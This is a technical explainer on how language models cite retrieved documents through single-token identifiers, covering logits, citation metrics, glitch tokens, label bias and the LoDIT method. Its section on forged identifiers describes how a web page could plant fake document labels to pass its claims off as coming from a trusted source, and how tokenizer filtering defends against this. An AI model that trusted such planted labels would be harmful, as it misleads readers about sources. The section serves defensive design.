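# Special Tokens as Document Identifiers: How Language Models Point to the Passages Behind Their Claims

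## Background: tokens, retrieved documents and what a citation claims

A document identifier is a short label that a language model can use in its output to refer to a document in its input. When a model answers a question from a set of documents, these labels let a reader trace a sentence of the answer to its source. Most systems use numbered markers such as [1]. Some researchers instead label each document with a single token (one entry in the model's vocabulary), often a rare one or one that the developers reserved. They can then see how high the model scores each document's label at each step of the answer.

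A reader can take a citation to mean that the document supports the sentence or that the model got the sentence from the document. These two claims often coincide, but they need different tests.

### Tokens, embeddings and logits

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, often including the space before it, while a rare word is split into several. A numbered marker also usually takes several tokens: an opening bracket, a digit and a closing bracket. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studies how a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starts a citation, and measures the model's score for the opening bracket. That token is the same whichever document the model then cites. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede,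 Moreno and colleagues, 2025) uses "AA", "BB" and eight similar letter pairs as labels, because each is a single token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. Although unusual, these pairs are ordinary tokens. A special token marks structure or has an assigned function, and the tokenizer does not produce it from ordinary text.

Inside the model a token is a list of numbers, its embedding, which the model learned in training. The model looks up the embedding of each token in the input and passes these lists through a stack of layers, where each position takes in information from the positions before it. From the final list at the last position it computes one raw score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.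 For token i with logit zᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, and the model had just written "A rib steak is a cut of".

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| beef | 5 | 148.4 | 86.7% |
| pork | 3 | 20.1 | 11.7% |
| AA | 1 | 2.7 | 1.6% |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a gap of 2 between two tokens always makes one about 7.4 times as probable as the other. Raising one token's logit also lowers the probabilities of the others. If the logit of "AA" rose from 1 to 3, the probability of "beef" would fall to 78.7%, even though its own logit stayed the same.

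The model then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. At every step it computes a logit for every token, including those it does not pick. Software with access to the logits can therefore read the score of the label "AA" while the model is writing an ordinary word such as "beef", even if the label never appears in the answer.

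### Retrieval-augmented generation

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, hold a great deal of factual knowledge, but that knowledge ends at a certain date and comes with no source for the reader to check. Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model documents when the user asks a question.

Suppose a user asks which part of the animal a rib steak comes from. A search program, called the retriever, compares the question with a collection of passages and returns the best matches. Here it returns two passages, which Albarede and colleagues use to illustrate their method. One is about the rib eye, a beef steak from the rib section, and says that this section runs from rib six to rib twelve. The other is about the rib steak, which butchers slice from the rib primal, one of the large pieces they first cut a carcass into.

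The system then labels the passages, say AA for the rib eye and BB for the rib steak. In the simplest of Albarede and colleagues' layouts, the identifier appears in angle brackets before and after the passage; a system with numbered markers would put "Document [1]" in front instead. The system puts the labelled passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model generates an answer token by token, such as "A rib steak comes from the rib primal, BB." Finally, ordinary software looks up the passage labelled BB and shows the user a link.

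The label has no lasting connection with the document. For the next question, BB may stand for a passage about tax law, and Albarede and colleagues assign their ten identifiers at random. Only its position in the prompt links the label to the passage, so the model has to work out the connection again each time.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, points out that a standard retrieval-based system needs an added mechanism for referring to its sources. Many systems have the model write source labels as part of the answer. Others search for a passage that matches each sentence after the answer is finished, so a passage first found in that search cannot have influenced the text.

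### Correctness and faithfulness

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A model is asked for the capital of Germany, and its prompt contains two documents, one that names Berlin as the capital and one that praises Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document.

That citation is correct because the document supports the statement. But a language model can name the capital of Germany without a document. It may have produced "Berlin" from memory, meaning from its weights, and then attached a document that happened to agree. In that case the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the document played no part in the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and report experimental evidence that it is common. A model that matched on the word "Berlin" alone might also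 cite the night-life document, and that citation would be wrong as well as unfaithful.

A faithful answer and a post-rationalized one look the same to a reader. In Van Dort and Heuss's example, a model recalls a drug interaction from its training data and cites a document that confirms it. They conclude that assessing faithfulness requires looking inside the model, which slightly overstates the case. A single answer cannot settle the matter, but a researcher can also change the document and ask again. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) does this by replacing a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. If the model repeats the false value, it used the passages, and if it gives the original value, it relied on memory. However, a model that follows an altered passage may still have drawn on memory when the passage and its memory agreed.

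How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants from the citation. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) argue that citations exist so that people can verify a response, and that a model should cite the relevant document even when it already has the information in memory. They distinguish this "corroborative" attribution from "contributive" attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input affected the output. Their position seems sound for readers who open the document and check the sentence, because the supporting text is the same regardless of what happened inside the model.

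Many readers do not open the cited document, though, and some could not judge it if they did. Wallat and colleagues are concerned with legal and medical questions, where the documents are complex and a citation may lead readers to trust the process behind an answer when they shouldn't. Whether the model used the document also matters when someone corrects an error in it. An answer that depended on the document should change, but an answer from the model's memory will stay the same and may still cite the corrected text.

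Albarede and colleagues, who build on Wallat and colleagues' definition, set three conditions for a faithful attribution, each stricter than the one before:

1. *Context-relatedness.* Every identifier in the attribution belongs to a document that was in the context, meaning the input the model received.
2. *Groundedness.* The content of the cited documents supports the statement.
3. *Causal generation.* The model relied on the cited documents to generate the statement.

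Software can check context-relatedness by comparing two lists. Checking groundedness requires a judgement about meaning, which researchers now mostly leave to another model. Checking causal generation requires an experiment on the model or an examination of its internal workings. Under this definition, faithfulness includes correctness, so citing a document that shaped a sentence but does not support it is unfaithful.

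### The ALCE benchmark

Most studies of citation quality measure groundedness, usually with the tools of a benchmark called ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, and Abbas and colleagues call its citation protocol the de facto standard. ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets. For each question, a system searches a large collection, writes an answer and cites 100-word passages, using numbered markers as identifiers. In the basic set-up, the prompt contains an instruction, two worked examples, typically the top five passages, and the question.

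| Dataset | Type of question | Collection | Example | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Ambiguous factual question with several short answers | Wikipedia, 21 million passages | When did the US break away from England? | Share of the reference answers that appear word for word |
| QAMPARI | Factual question with a list as its answer | Wikipedia, 21 million passages | Which films have Gong Li as a member of their cast? | Precision and recall of the list; five correct items count as full recall |
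| ELI5 | How, why and what questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | Sphere, a filtered web crawl, 899 million passages | How do student loans affect getting a mortgage? | Share of three reference claims that follow from the answer |

The two citation scores use an entailment model, which takes two texts and outputs 1 if the second follows from the first and 0 if it does not. ALCE uses one called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters. ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement, or each item if the answer is a list.

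*Citation recall* for a statement is 1 if the statement has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0.

*Citation precision* scores each citation separately and penalises irrelevant ones. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the statement on its own and the remaining cited passages still do. A citation scores 1 if it is not irrelevant and the statement has a recall of 1. ALCE averages recall and precision over the whole answer.

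With the rib steak passages, and an entailment model that makes no mistakes, the definitions give these results:

| Statement | Cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rib steak comes from the rib primal. | BB | 1 | BB: 1 |
| A rib steak comes from the rib primal. | AA, BB | 1 | AA: 0, BB: 1 |
| A rib steak comes from the rib primal. | AA | 0 | AA: 0 |
| The rib section runs from rib six to rib twelve, and a rib steak comes from the rib primal. | AA, BB | 1 | AA: 1, BB: 1 |

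In the last row, neither passage supports the whole sentence by itself, but removing either would leave half of it unsupported, so both count as precise.

Entailment models make mistakes. Gao and colleagues asked human annotators to judge a sample of answers and found that the automatic verdict matched theirs in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. One known weakness of TRUE is that it has no category for partial support. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate the citations of each statement from 1 to 5. ALCE-style scores for whole responses correlated with those ratings at only 0.17 to 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This gap partly reflects what the annotators judged. Gao and colleagues' annotators judged only whether the passages supported the sentence, which is also what the metric measures. Xu and colleagues' annotators also marked citations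 down for redundancy, or for pointing to a weak source when a better one was available. ALCE's scores are therefore a fair measure of support for fairly simple statements, but a poor measure of overall citation quality. Their value as a measure of support is doubtful in complex cases, where Buchmann and Gurevych cite work showing that the accuracy of automatic judges fell to about 50%.

ALCE's score for the answer has a different problem, because a model can do well on it without using any documents. Gao and colleagues had the 2023 version of ChatGPT answer without passages, then used a retriever to find a matching passage for each sentence. On ASQA, citation recall was 26.7, compared with 73.6 when the model was given five passages. The score for the answer fell only from 40.4 to 38.3, and on ELI5 it rose from 12.0 to 18.6.

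### The Trust-Align scores

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) revised the ALCE scores to address this problem in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. They call their training method Trust-Align and their measure Trust-Score, but Albarede and colleagues use "Trust-Align" for the evaluation too. The evaluation uses the same three datasets and the same kind of numbered marker as ALCE, and it has three parts.

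All of them depend on whether a question is *answerable*, meaning that the retrieved documents entail at least one claim of the reference answer. String matching alone cannot establish this. Song and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of state parks in Virginia, where the reference answer is 38 and a retrieved document mentions 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail. They therefore confirm each match with TRUE.

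**Answer correctness (F1AC)** counts only the reference claims that the documents contain. Suppose a question has four reference claims and the retrieved passages contain two of them. A model that gives only those two would score 50% under ALCE's recall and 100% here. A model that adds the other two from memory would score 100% under both, so adding them raises only the ALCE score. Song and colleagues sum these scores over the answerable questions that the model answered. Dividing the sum by the number of all the questions the model answered gives precision (P), and dividing it by the number of answerable questions gives recall (R). F1AC is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which stays low if either is low. Answering an unanswerable question lowers precision, even if the answer is right.

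**Grounded refusal (F1GR)** measures whether the model answers when it should and declines when it should. It is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for answering the answerable questions and one for refusing the unanswerable ones. In Song and colleagues' test set, 610 of the 948 ASQA questions are answerable, but only 295 of the 1,000 QAMPARI questions are. By their formula, a model that answered everything would score about 39 out of 100 on ASQA and 23 on QAMPARI, while one that refused everything would score about 26 and 41. A model can therefore score about 40 without distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

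**Citation groundedness (F1GC)** is the harmonic mean of ALCE's citation recall and precision, taken over the questions that the model answered. Song and colleagues' formula for precision, as stated, omits ALCE's requirement that the statement have a recall of 1. A lone citation that supports nothing would then count as precise, because no other citation makes it superfluous. The statement's recall would still be 0, which limits how much this inflates the combined score.

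The TRUST score is the unweighted average of F1AC, F1GR and F1GC, so a gain can come entirely from better refusals, even if the citations don't improve. Albarede and colleagues aim for faithful attribution and evaluate their method with these scores. They state that F1GC covers context-relatedness and groundedness. None of the three scores measures whether the model relied on the document it cited.

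## What makes a token usable as a document identifier

Any vocabulary entry could in principle label a document, since every entry has a logit at every step, but most would make poor labels. The word "the" often has a high logit regardless of what is in the document it labels, and an entry that never appeared in training has a very low one. A developer who wants a better label can choose a rare existing entry, use a slot that the model's makers left empty, or add a new entry.

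### Three ways to obtain an identifier token

The three options differ in what the token's embedding holds at the start. A token has two embeddings. The model looks up the *input embedding* when the token appears in the text. It uses the *output embedding* to compute the token's logit, by multiplying it number by number with the final list at the current position and adding up the products. Some models use the same numbers for both. An in-context label depends on both embeddings, because the model uses the input embedding to recognise the label in the prompt and the output embedding to compute its logit.

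Training can leave either of them in a poor state. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, on a smaller set of texts, so the vocabulary can include strings that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these entries under-trained. Their title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", an entry in GPT-2's vocabulary that became known for causing strange output in models that read it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) likewise explains that such "glitch tokens" occurred too rarely in training to form stable embeddings.

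A training text changes a token's input embedding only if it contains the token. If no text does, the embedding keeps its small initial values, or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay. The output embedding changes at every step, because training lowers the score of every token except the correct next one. This pushes the output embeddings of tokens that are never correct in much the same direction. As Land and Bartolo explain, the model can then give these tokens highly negative logits.

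The model has learned never to write an untrained entry, so the entry is not a blank label. Untrained entries are also nearly interchangeable because their logits rise and fall together, so the model cannot use them to tell documents apart until further training separates them.

**A rare existing entry** may have this problem. Land and Bartolo ranked the tokens of many open models by how untrained their embeddings looked, then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2%. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% even in prompts designed to produce it. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary failed this test. In Llama 3 8B, 556 tokens (0.4%) failed.

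Later figures are much higher. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this definition, 17.17% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vocabulary and 11.86% of those in Qwen3.8-27B's were glitch tokens. The broader definition probably explains much of the increase. Of the three tasks, only repetition matters for a document label, since a model can cite "AA" correctly without being able to count its letters. Letter pairs such as "AA" probably pass the repetition test because they are common as battery sizes, initials and abbreviations.

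Tang and colleagues also repair glitch tokens by replacing each one in the input with a sequence of well-trained tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average across ten models. It does not work for document identifiers, though, because each identifier would then consist of several tokens.

Developers include **reserved slots**, which are untrained by design, so that others can fine-tune the model without changing its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo counted 1,542 untrained special tokens in AI21's Jamba v0.1. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of tokenizers for programming code, describes two forms: named entries marked as unused, as in CodeGemma, and embeddings beyond the end of the vocabulary with no text attached, as in Qwen 2.5 Coder. Either kind needs fine-tuning before it can serve as a label. A developer should also check that the slot is untrained,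 because Land and Bartolo often found signs of training in special tokens they had expected to be untrained. This is probably because web pages about language models print the names of these tokens, and some tokenizers convert the names into the tokens themselves.

**A new entry** adds a row to the model's embedding tables. The developer chooses the starting values, commonly small random numbers or the average of the existing embeddings. If the output embedding starts as the average, the new token's initial logit is the average of all the other logits. Its initial probability is therefore always below one divided by the vocabulary size, or less than 0.0008% for Llama 3's 128,256 entries. New entries that start from the same average are also identical, so training has to separate them, as with reserved slots.

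The number of parameters that identifiers add to a model depends on how many identifiers the system needs. Pradeep, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Generative Retrieval Scale to Millions of Passages?*, tested persistent identifiers, giving each document in a collection its own new token. The model answers a search in a single step, and sorting the logits of these tokens gives the ranking. This adds one embedding per document. With 8.8 million passages, their largest collection, and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, that would be 8.8 billion parameters. Labels that the system reassigns for each question add far fewer. Ten of them, with input and output embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, add 81,920 parameters.

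| Source of the token | Embeddings at the start | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rare existing entry | Hold the string's ordinary uses; weak if the entry is very rare | The model can often copy the label already; training weakens old associations and ties the score to the document |
| Reserved slot | Input near zero or at small initial values; output gives a very low logit, similar for all slots | Both embeddings, with enough examples to separate the labels |
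| New entry | Whatever the developer puts there | Both embeddings, as above; the tokenizer also changes |

### Requirements for a label

Albarede and colleagues used ordinary letter pairs as labels and chose them by two criteria. Each label had to be a single token in the Llama 3.1 tokenizer and very unlikely to appear in the text used for fine-tuning and evaluation. This gave them ten labels: AA, BB, CC, DD, EE, FF, GG, HH, II and JJ.

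| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| One vocabulary entry | The score is spread over several steps and is hard to compare |
| Rare in the documents and answers | The label's logit rises because the string is a likely next word |
| Unique within the prompt | One citation points to two documents |
| Trained embedding | The model cannot recognise or reproduce the label |
| Little prior preference | Some labels attract citations whatever their documents contain |
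| Random assignment to documents | The model links a label with a search rank or a kind of document |
| Enough identifiers for the context | Some documents have no label |
| No working copies in document text | A document can pass its text off as another's |

Some of these requirements conflict. A string that is rare everywhere is likely to be under-trained, so the best existing token is one that was fairly common in the model's training data but hardly occurs in the documents at hand. By that standard, "II" looks like a poor choice. It ends the phrase "World War II", which must occur often in Wikipedia, the source of the passages for two of the three test datasets. After the model writes "World War", the logit of "II" will be high even if the document it labels is about beef. Albarede and colleagues reduce this problem by citing a document only if its label scores highly on most tokens of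 a sentence, so a single high score does not produce a citation.

Whether a string is a single entry can depend on what comes before it. Many tokenizers store a word with a preceding space separately from the same word without one. Albarede and colleagues write the opening label with a space after the angle bracket, as "< AA>", which presumably makes the label the same entry as when it follows a word in the answer.

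Labels need to be unique only within one prompt. This is harder to ensure in a conversation with several searches, because earlier passages may still be in the context when the system labels new ones. If the system starts again at AA, two documents share that label.

Ten labels are enough for the five passages that Albarede and colleagues normally use. They also tried contexts of two to ten documents, and scores were best at five, the number used in training. Other set-ups need more labels. Buchmann and Gurevych's benchmark, for example, gives the model about 20 documents per question. Two-letter strings offer 676 combinations, but many are words or common abbreviations, and some may not be single tokens. Reserved slots avoid both problems. With more labels, though, each one gets less training. If every training example has five documents, each label appears in half of the examples when there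 are ten labels, but in one in twenty when there are 100.

### Why a single entry is easier to score

Consider the numbered marker [12] in a tokenizer that splits it into an opening bracket, "1", "2" and a closing bracket. The model produces it in four steps, and each step has its own probability, which depends on the tokens before it. Multiplying the four gives the probability of the whole marker. Since each factor is at most 1, markers with more tokens tend to have smaller products. Buchmann and Gurevych correct for this by taking the geometric mean. For a marker c with |c| tokens,

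score(c) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p|c|)^(1/|c|)

where each p is the probability of one token given everything before it.

This correction can introduce its own error. Suppose the model opens a bracket with probability 0.2 and is then equally likely to cite document 3 or 12, so it gives "3" and "1" a probability of 0.5 each. For simplicity, the remaining tokens have probability 1.

| Marker | Token probabilities | Product | Length-normalised score |
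|---|---|---|---|
| [3] | 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.10 | 0.10^(1/3) = 0.46 |
| [12] | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.10^(1/4) = 0.56 |

Both markers are equally probable, but [12] has the higher normalised score because it contains an extra token that the model predicts with certainty. The unnormalised product is right in this case, but it would be too low for the longer marker if each additional token lowered the probability for reasons unrelated to the document, such as the possibility of a different citation format. Tokenizers that store "12" as one token avoid the mismatch for numbers of this size.

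A multi-token marker also has no complete score while the model is writing ordinary words. Just before the word "beef", software can read the logit of the opening bracket, but every document's marker starts with that same token. To compare documents 3 and 12 at that point, the software would have to add a bracket to the text, run the model again and read the probabilities of the digits. Those probabilities describe a different situation, because the text now contains the start of a citation. Buchmann and Gurevych score only the markers that the model writes and give all other documents a score of 0.

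With identifier tokens, software can compare any two documents at every step by subtracting one token's logit from the other's. The difference gives the exact relative probability of the two tokens, but it is evidence about the documents only if the model has no preference between the tokens themselves.

### Preferences for particular labels

Most of the evidence on models' preferences for particular labels comes from multiple-choice tests, in which a model answers a question by choosing a letter from A to D. This resembles citation by identifier token because the model has to connect a short label with a text elsewhere in the prompt. However, several documents can support one statement, and a letter such as "C" has a long history as an exam answer that "CC" lacks. The same kinds of bias are likely to affect document labels, but their size may be quite different.

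In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models on three benchmarks. In one experiment, they moved the correct answer to the same letter for every question. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Llama-30B's score rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the answer was always A and fell to 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5's scores ranged from 60.9% with D to 74.2% with C.

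These results could reflect a preference for a letter or for a place in the list, since A normally comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B might stand beside any of the options. They also removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option. Their measure of bias starts from the share of questions the model gets right for each correct letter, and takes the standard deviation of those shares. A value of 0 means that the model does equally well whichever letter is correct. GPT-3.5 gave these results:

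| Labels | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Same letters, shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Shuffling the letters, which breaks the link between letter and position, barely changed the bias, but removing them almost eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that token bias is a primary cause. Results for other models were less clear. Without letters, Llama-30B kept a pronounced bias, and the bias of Llama-2-70B grew slightly on two benchmarks, which suggests that its preferences for letters and for positions had partly cancelled out. Changing the symbols had mixed effects on GPT-3.5. On MMLU, digits reduced the bias to 3.8 and lower-case letters raised it to 6.8. An instruction to consider the options without bias did not help.

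Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, reached a different conclusion about the stronger models of the time. They ran six models on six tasks and counted how often the chosen content changed between two versions of a question. They tested sensitivity to labels by reversing the letters while keeping the options in place, and sensitivity to order by reversing the options with their letters attached. PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to order than to labels in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, reversing the letters changed 24.2% of GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 31.0% for reversing the order. The three Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

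Zheng and colleagues looked for a lasting preference for certain letters, while Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, including those where the model was nearly undecided and any disturbance could change its choice. A model can therefore clearly prefer certain letters and still react more strongly to a new order. Both effects matter for document identifiers, and replacing one set of symbols with another is unlikely to remove either.

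Newer models are less biased, but still biased. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the answer-moving test with models from Qwen3-1.7B up to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. When the models answered directly, without worked examples, the gap between the best and the worst letter was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first reduced the gap for most models, to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6. Because the letters remained in alphabetical order, this test cannot show whether the bias comes from the letter or its position.

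Li and colleagues also gave the models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the prompt. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. This test is closer to retrieval-augmented generation, but it measures whether the answer was right, not which document the model would cite. It is also unclear whether prior reasoning makes identifier logits fairer, because software reads them at every word rather than after the model deliberately chooses between documents.

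Document identifiers must differ from one another, which rules out one remedy from multiple-choice testing. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) gave every option the same label, a dash, and had 13 open models answer with the full text of an option. The variance in accuracy across different placements of the correct answer fell to about a third. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same constraint for models that pick job candidates from a list, because the output has to refer to people by identifiers.

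Nowak and colleagues also found that models pick up label habits from the prompt itself. They built 1,000 questions from random words, so no answer made sense and guessing would score 25%. After five worked examples, some models scored above 95% by following the pattern of correct answers in the examples. A citation prompt whose examples always cite the first label could create the same kind of habit.

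### Correcting the scores and shuffling the labels

If the bias toward each label is fixed, software can subtract it. Zheng and colleagues assume that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to the product of a prior for the letter and the model's score for the option beside it. They estimate the prior by rearranging the options for a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divide it out for the rest. With logits, this means subtracting it. Suppose AA has a logit of 3.0 and BB has 2.5, but AA's logit averages 1.0 higher than BB's regardless of which documents they label. Subtracting 1.0 from AA's logit gives 2.0, so BB scores higher.

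This works for a multiple-choice question because the model chooses a letter once, at a known point. Identifier logits have to be meaningful at every word of an answer, and the model's preference among the labels changes from word to word, as the "World War II" example shows, so a single correction for each label would be too crude. Albarede and colleagues instead fine-tune the model and assign the labels at random.

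A small calculation shows why random assignment helps. A model in training receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Take two documents labelled AA and BB, and a model that ignores what they contain:

| Prediction | Average penalty if AA is correct 80% of the time | Average penalty if AA is correct 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AA 80%, BB 20% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
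| AA 50%, BB 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If AA usually marks the right document, as it would if a system always gave AA to the retriever's top result, training teaches the model to prefer AA. When labels are assigned at random, that preference raises the penalty. Without reading the documents, the model can do no better than treat the labels as equally likely, which gives a penalty of 0.69. To get below that, it has to work out which document each label belongs to.

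Experiments with fine-tuned models fit this explanation. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on multiple-choice questions and then moved the correct answers to different positions. The correct letters were spread about evenly in the training data for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but unevenly in the data for MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy shifted by an average of 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA and 7.7 on MMLU, and the 13-billion-parameter model's by 2.8 and 3.8. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so label balance may not explain the whole gap. They then added training examples that paired letters with wrong answers and taught the models to give those pairs a low probability. This reduced the shift on MMLU from 7.7 to 2.7 points for the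 smaller model and from 3.8 to 3.0 for the larger one.

Random labels don't stop a model from favoring passages in certain positions. If the best passage always comes first in training, the model can learn to cite whichever label is first, so the order of the passages should vary too. Albarede and colleagues trained a model with random labels, then tested it with labels in random and alphabetical order and with passages ranked from best to worst and from worst to best. The choice of labels made little difference from about 40% of the way through the first of two passes over the training data, and the effect of passage order had faded by the end of training. Because the model was trained with random labels in every test, the results don't show how much bias alphabetical labels would have caused in training.

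Shuffling may also leave some inconsistency, because training treats each order as a separate example, so a model that does well on one order and badly on another is not penalised for the inconsistency. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, address this with reinforcement learning. They present each question in five orders and add a reward when an answer matches the content that the model chose most often across the five. They report less selection bias than with earlier methods on seven benchmarks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning against order effects on one dataset generally reduces them on others, although one of its bias measures did not improve. Neither study tested document labels in long answers.

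### Preventing forged identifiers

A label is reliable only if the system's own software is its sole source. If the passage labelled AA also contains the token BB, the model may connect part of that passage with document BB. This can happen by accident, as when a passage about batteries contains "AA". The author of a web page could also do it deliberately, by adding text that imitates the end of one labelled passage and the start of another. The page's claims could then appear to come from a more trustworthy source, and the model's citation would send readers to that source.

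Reserved tokens make it easier to prevent retrieved text from imitating a document label. In a document, the name of a reserved token is a string of characters, and the tokenizer's settings determine whether that string becomes the token. A well-designed system turns this conversion off for retrieved text, so that the string splits into ordinary tokens, or it deletes the string. It then inserts the real labels by their numbers in the vocabulary. After deleting a string, the system has to check the text again, because the characters on either side may have joined to form another reserved token's name.

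This protection is not automatic. Land and Bartolo unexpectedly found that some special tokens had been trained, which suggests that some tokenizers convert the names of special tokens in ordinary text into the tokens themselves. They also found that the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming code, has no entry for one byte value, and that text containing this byte produces the special token that marks the end of a document. A filter that searches the text for names would miss this. It is safer to check the token numbers after tokenization and reject any identifier that the system did not insert.

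Letter pairs cannot be protected the same way, because a filter that removed every "AA" would damage passages that use it legitimately. The software can instead choose, for each question, labels that do not occur in the retrieved passages. Assigning labels at random is a weak defence on its own, because with ten known labels and five passages, half of the labels are in use at any time. Even a perfect filter stops only counterfeit labels, so a document can still contain a claim in ordinary words that another source agrees with it, and the model may treat that claim as true.

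## Training experiments that read the identifier's score as the answer is written

Albarede and colleagues chose their letter pairs for a method called LoDIT (Logits of Document Identifier Tokens), published in August 2025. A model trained with LoDIT writes an answer from the labelled documents without any citations, and software reads the logits of the labels at every token. At the end of each sentence, the software cites the documents whose labels scored highly on most of that sentence's tokens.

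Reading the identifiers' logits takes very little extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. It also rules out citations of documents not in the prompt, since the software only considers labels that it put there. Albarede and colleagues also claim that the logits capture the causal effect of each document on the answer, but their experiments do not test this.

### The premise from document ranking

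The idea that a label's logit reflects how relevant its document is comes from research on search engines. In *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) gave a model a query and a few passages labelled A, B, C and so on, and asked for the label of the most relevant one. Sorting the passages by their labels' logits then gives a full ranking from a single run of the model.

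They tested this on Flan-T5, a family of open models from Google. A keyword search supplied 100 passages per query, and the model re-ranked them in overlapping groups of four. The older method used for comparison had the model write out each group's order as a list of numbered markers. The scores below are for a standard set of search queries from 2019. They range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten.

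| Size of Flan-T5 | Model writes the order | Software sorts by label logits |
|---|---|---|
| 780 million parameters | 0.561 | 0.669 |
| 3 billion | 0.569 | 0.689 |
| 11 billion | 0.662 | 0.701 |

Sorting by logits also cut the time per query for the smallest model from 54.2 to 10 seconds. The gain in quality did not fully carry over to eight other collections, where sorting by logits was on average slightly better for the two smaller models and slightly worse for the largest (0.483 against 0.493).

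Podolak, Perić and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Beyond Reproducibility* and confirmed the main result, with scores of 0.561 and 0.665 for the smallest model. They also ranked passages with models from the Llama family, which LoDIT uses, but their set-up gave no access to those models' logits, so the models had to write the label. Their paper therefore does not test the result for logits on that family. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) extends the approach from small groups of candidates to the whole pool.

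Ranking is an easier setting than citation. A ranking prompt tells the model to output a label, so a label is a natural next token, whereas LoDIT reads the labels' scores in the middle of a sentence, where a label would not normally come next. Ranking also needs only the order of the documents. Zhuang and colleagues point out that their logits indicate a preference among documents and do not directly represent the relevance of any one of them. A citation system has to decide whether a document is good enough to cite, since sometimes none of them are.

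Part of a label's score is also independent of the document. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) measures that part by giving a model the usual ranking prompt with every document left blank. Any difference between the labels' scores must then come from the labels or their positions, and the method subtracts it from the real scores.

Setwise ranking is therefore a reason to try label logits for citation, but it does not show that they will work. LoDIT relies on training to connect the logits to citation.

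### Marking the documents

Albarede and colleagues compared three ways of attaching a label to a passage:

| Scheme | Position of the label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | At each end of the passage | < BB>A rib steak is … BB |
| Around each sentence | At each end of every sentence | The same pattern, repeated for each sentence |
| All words | Before every word | BB A BB rib BB steak BB is … |

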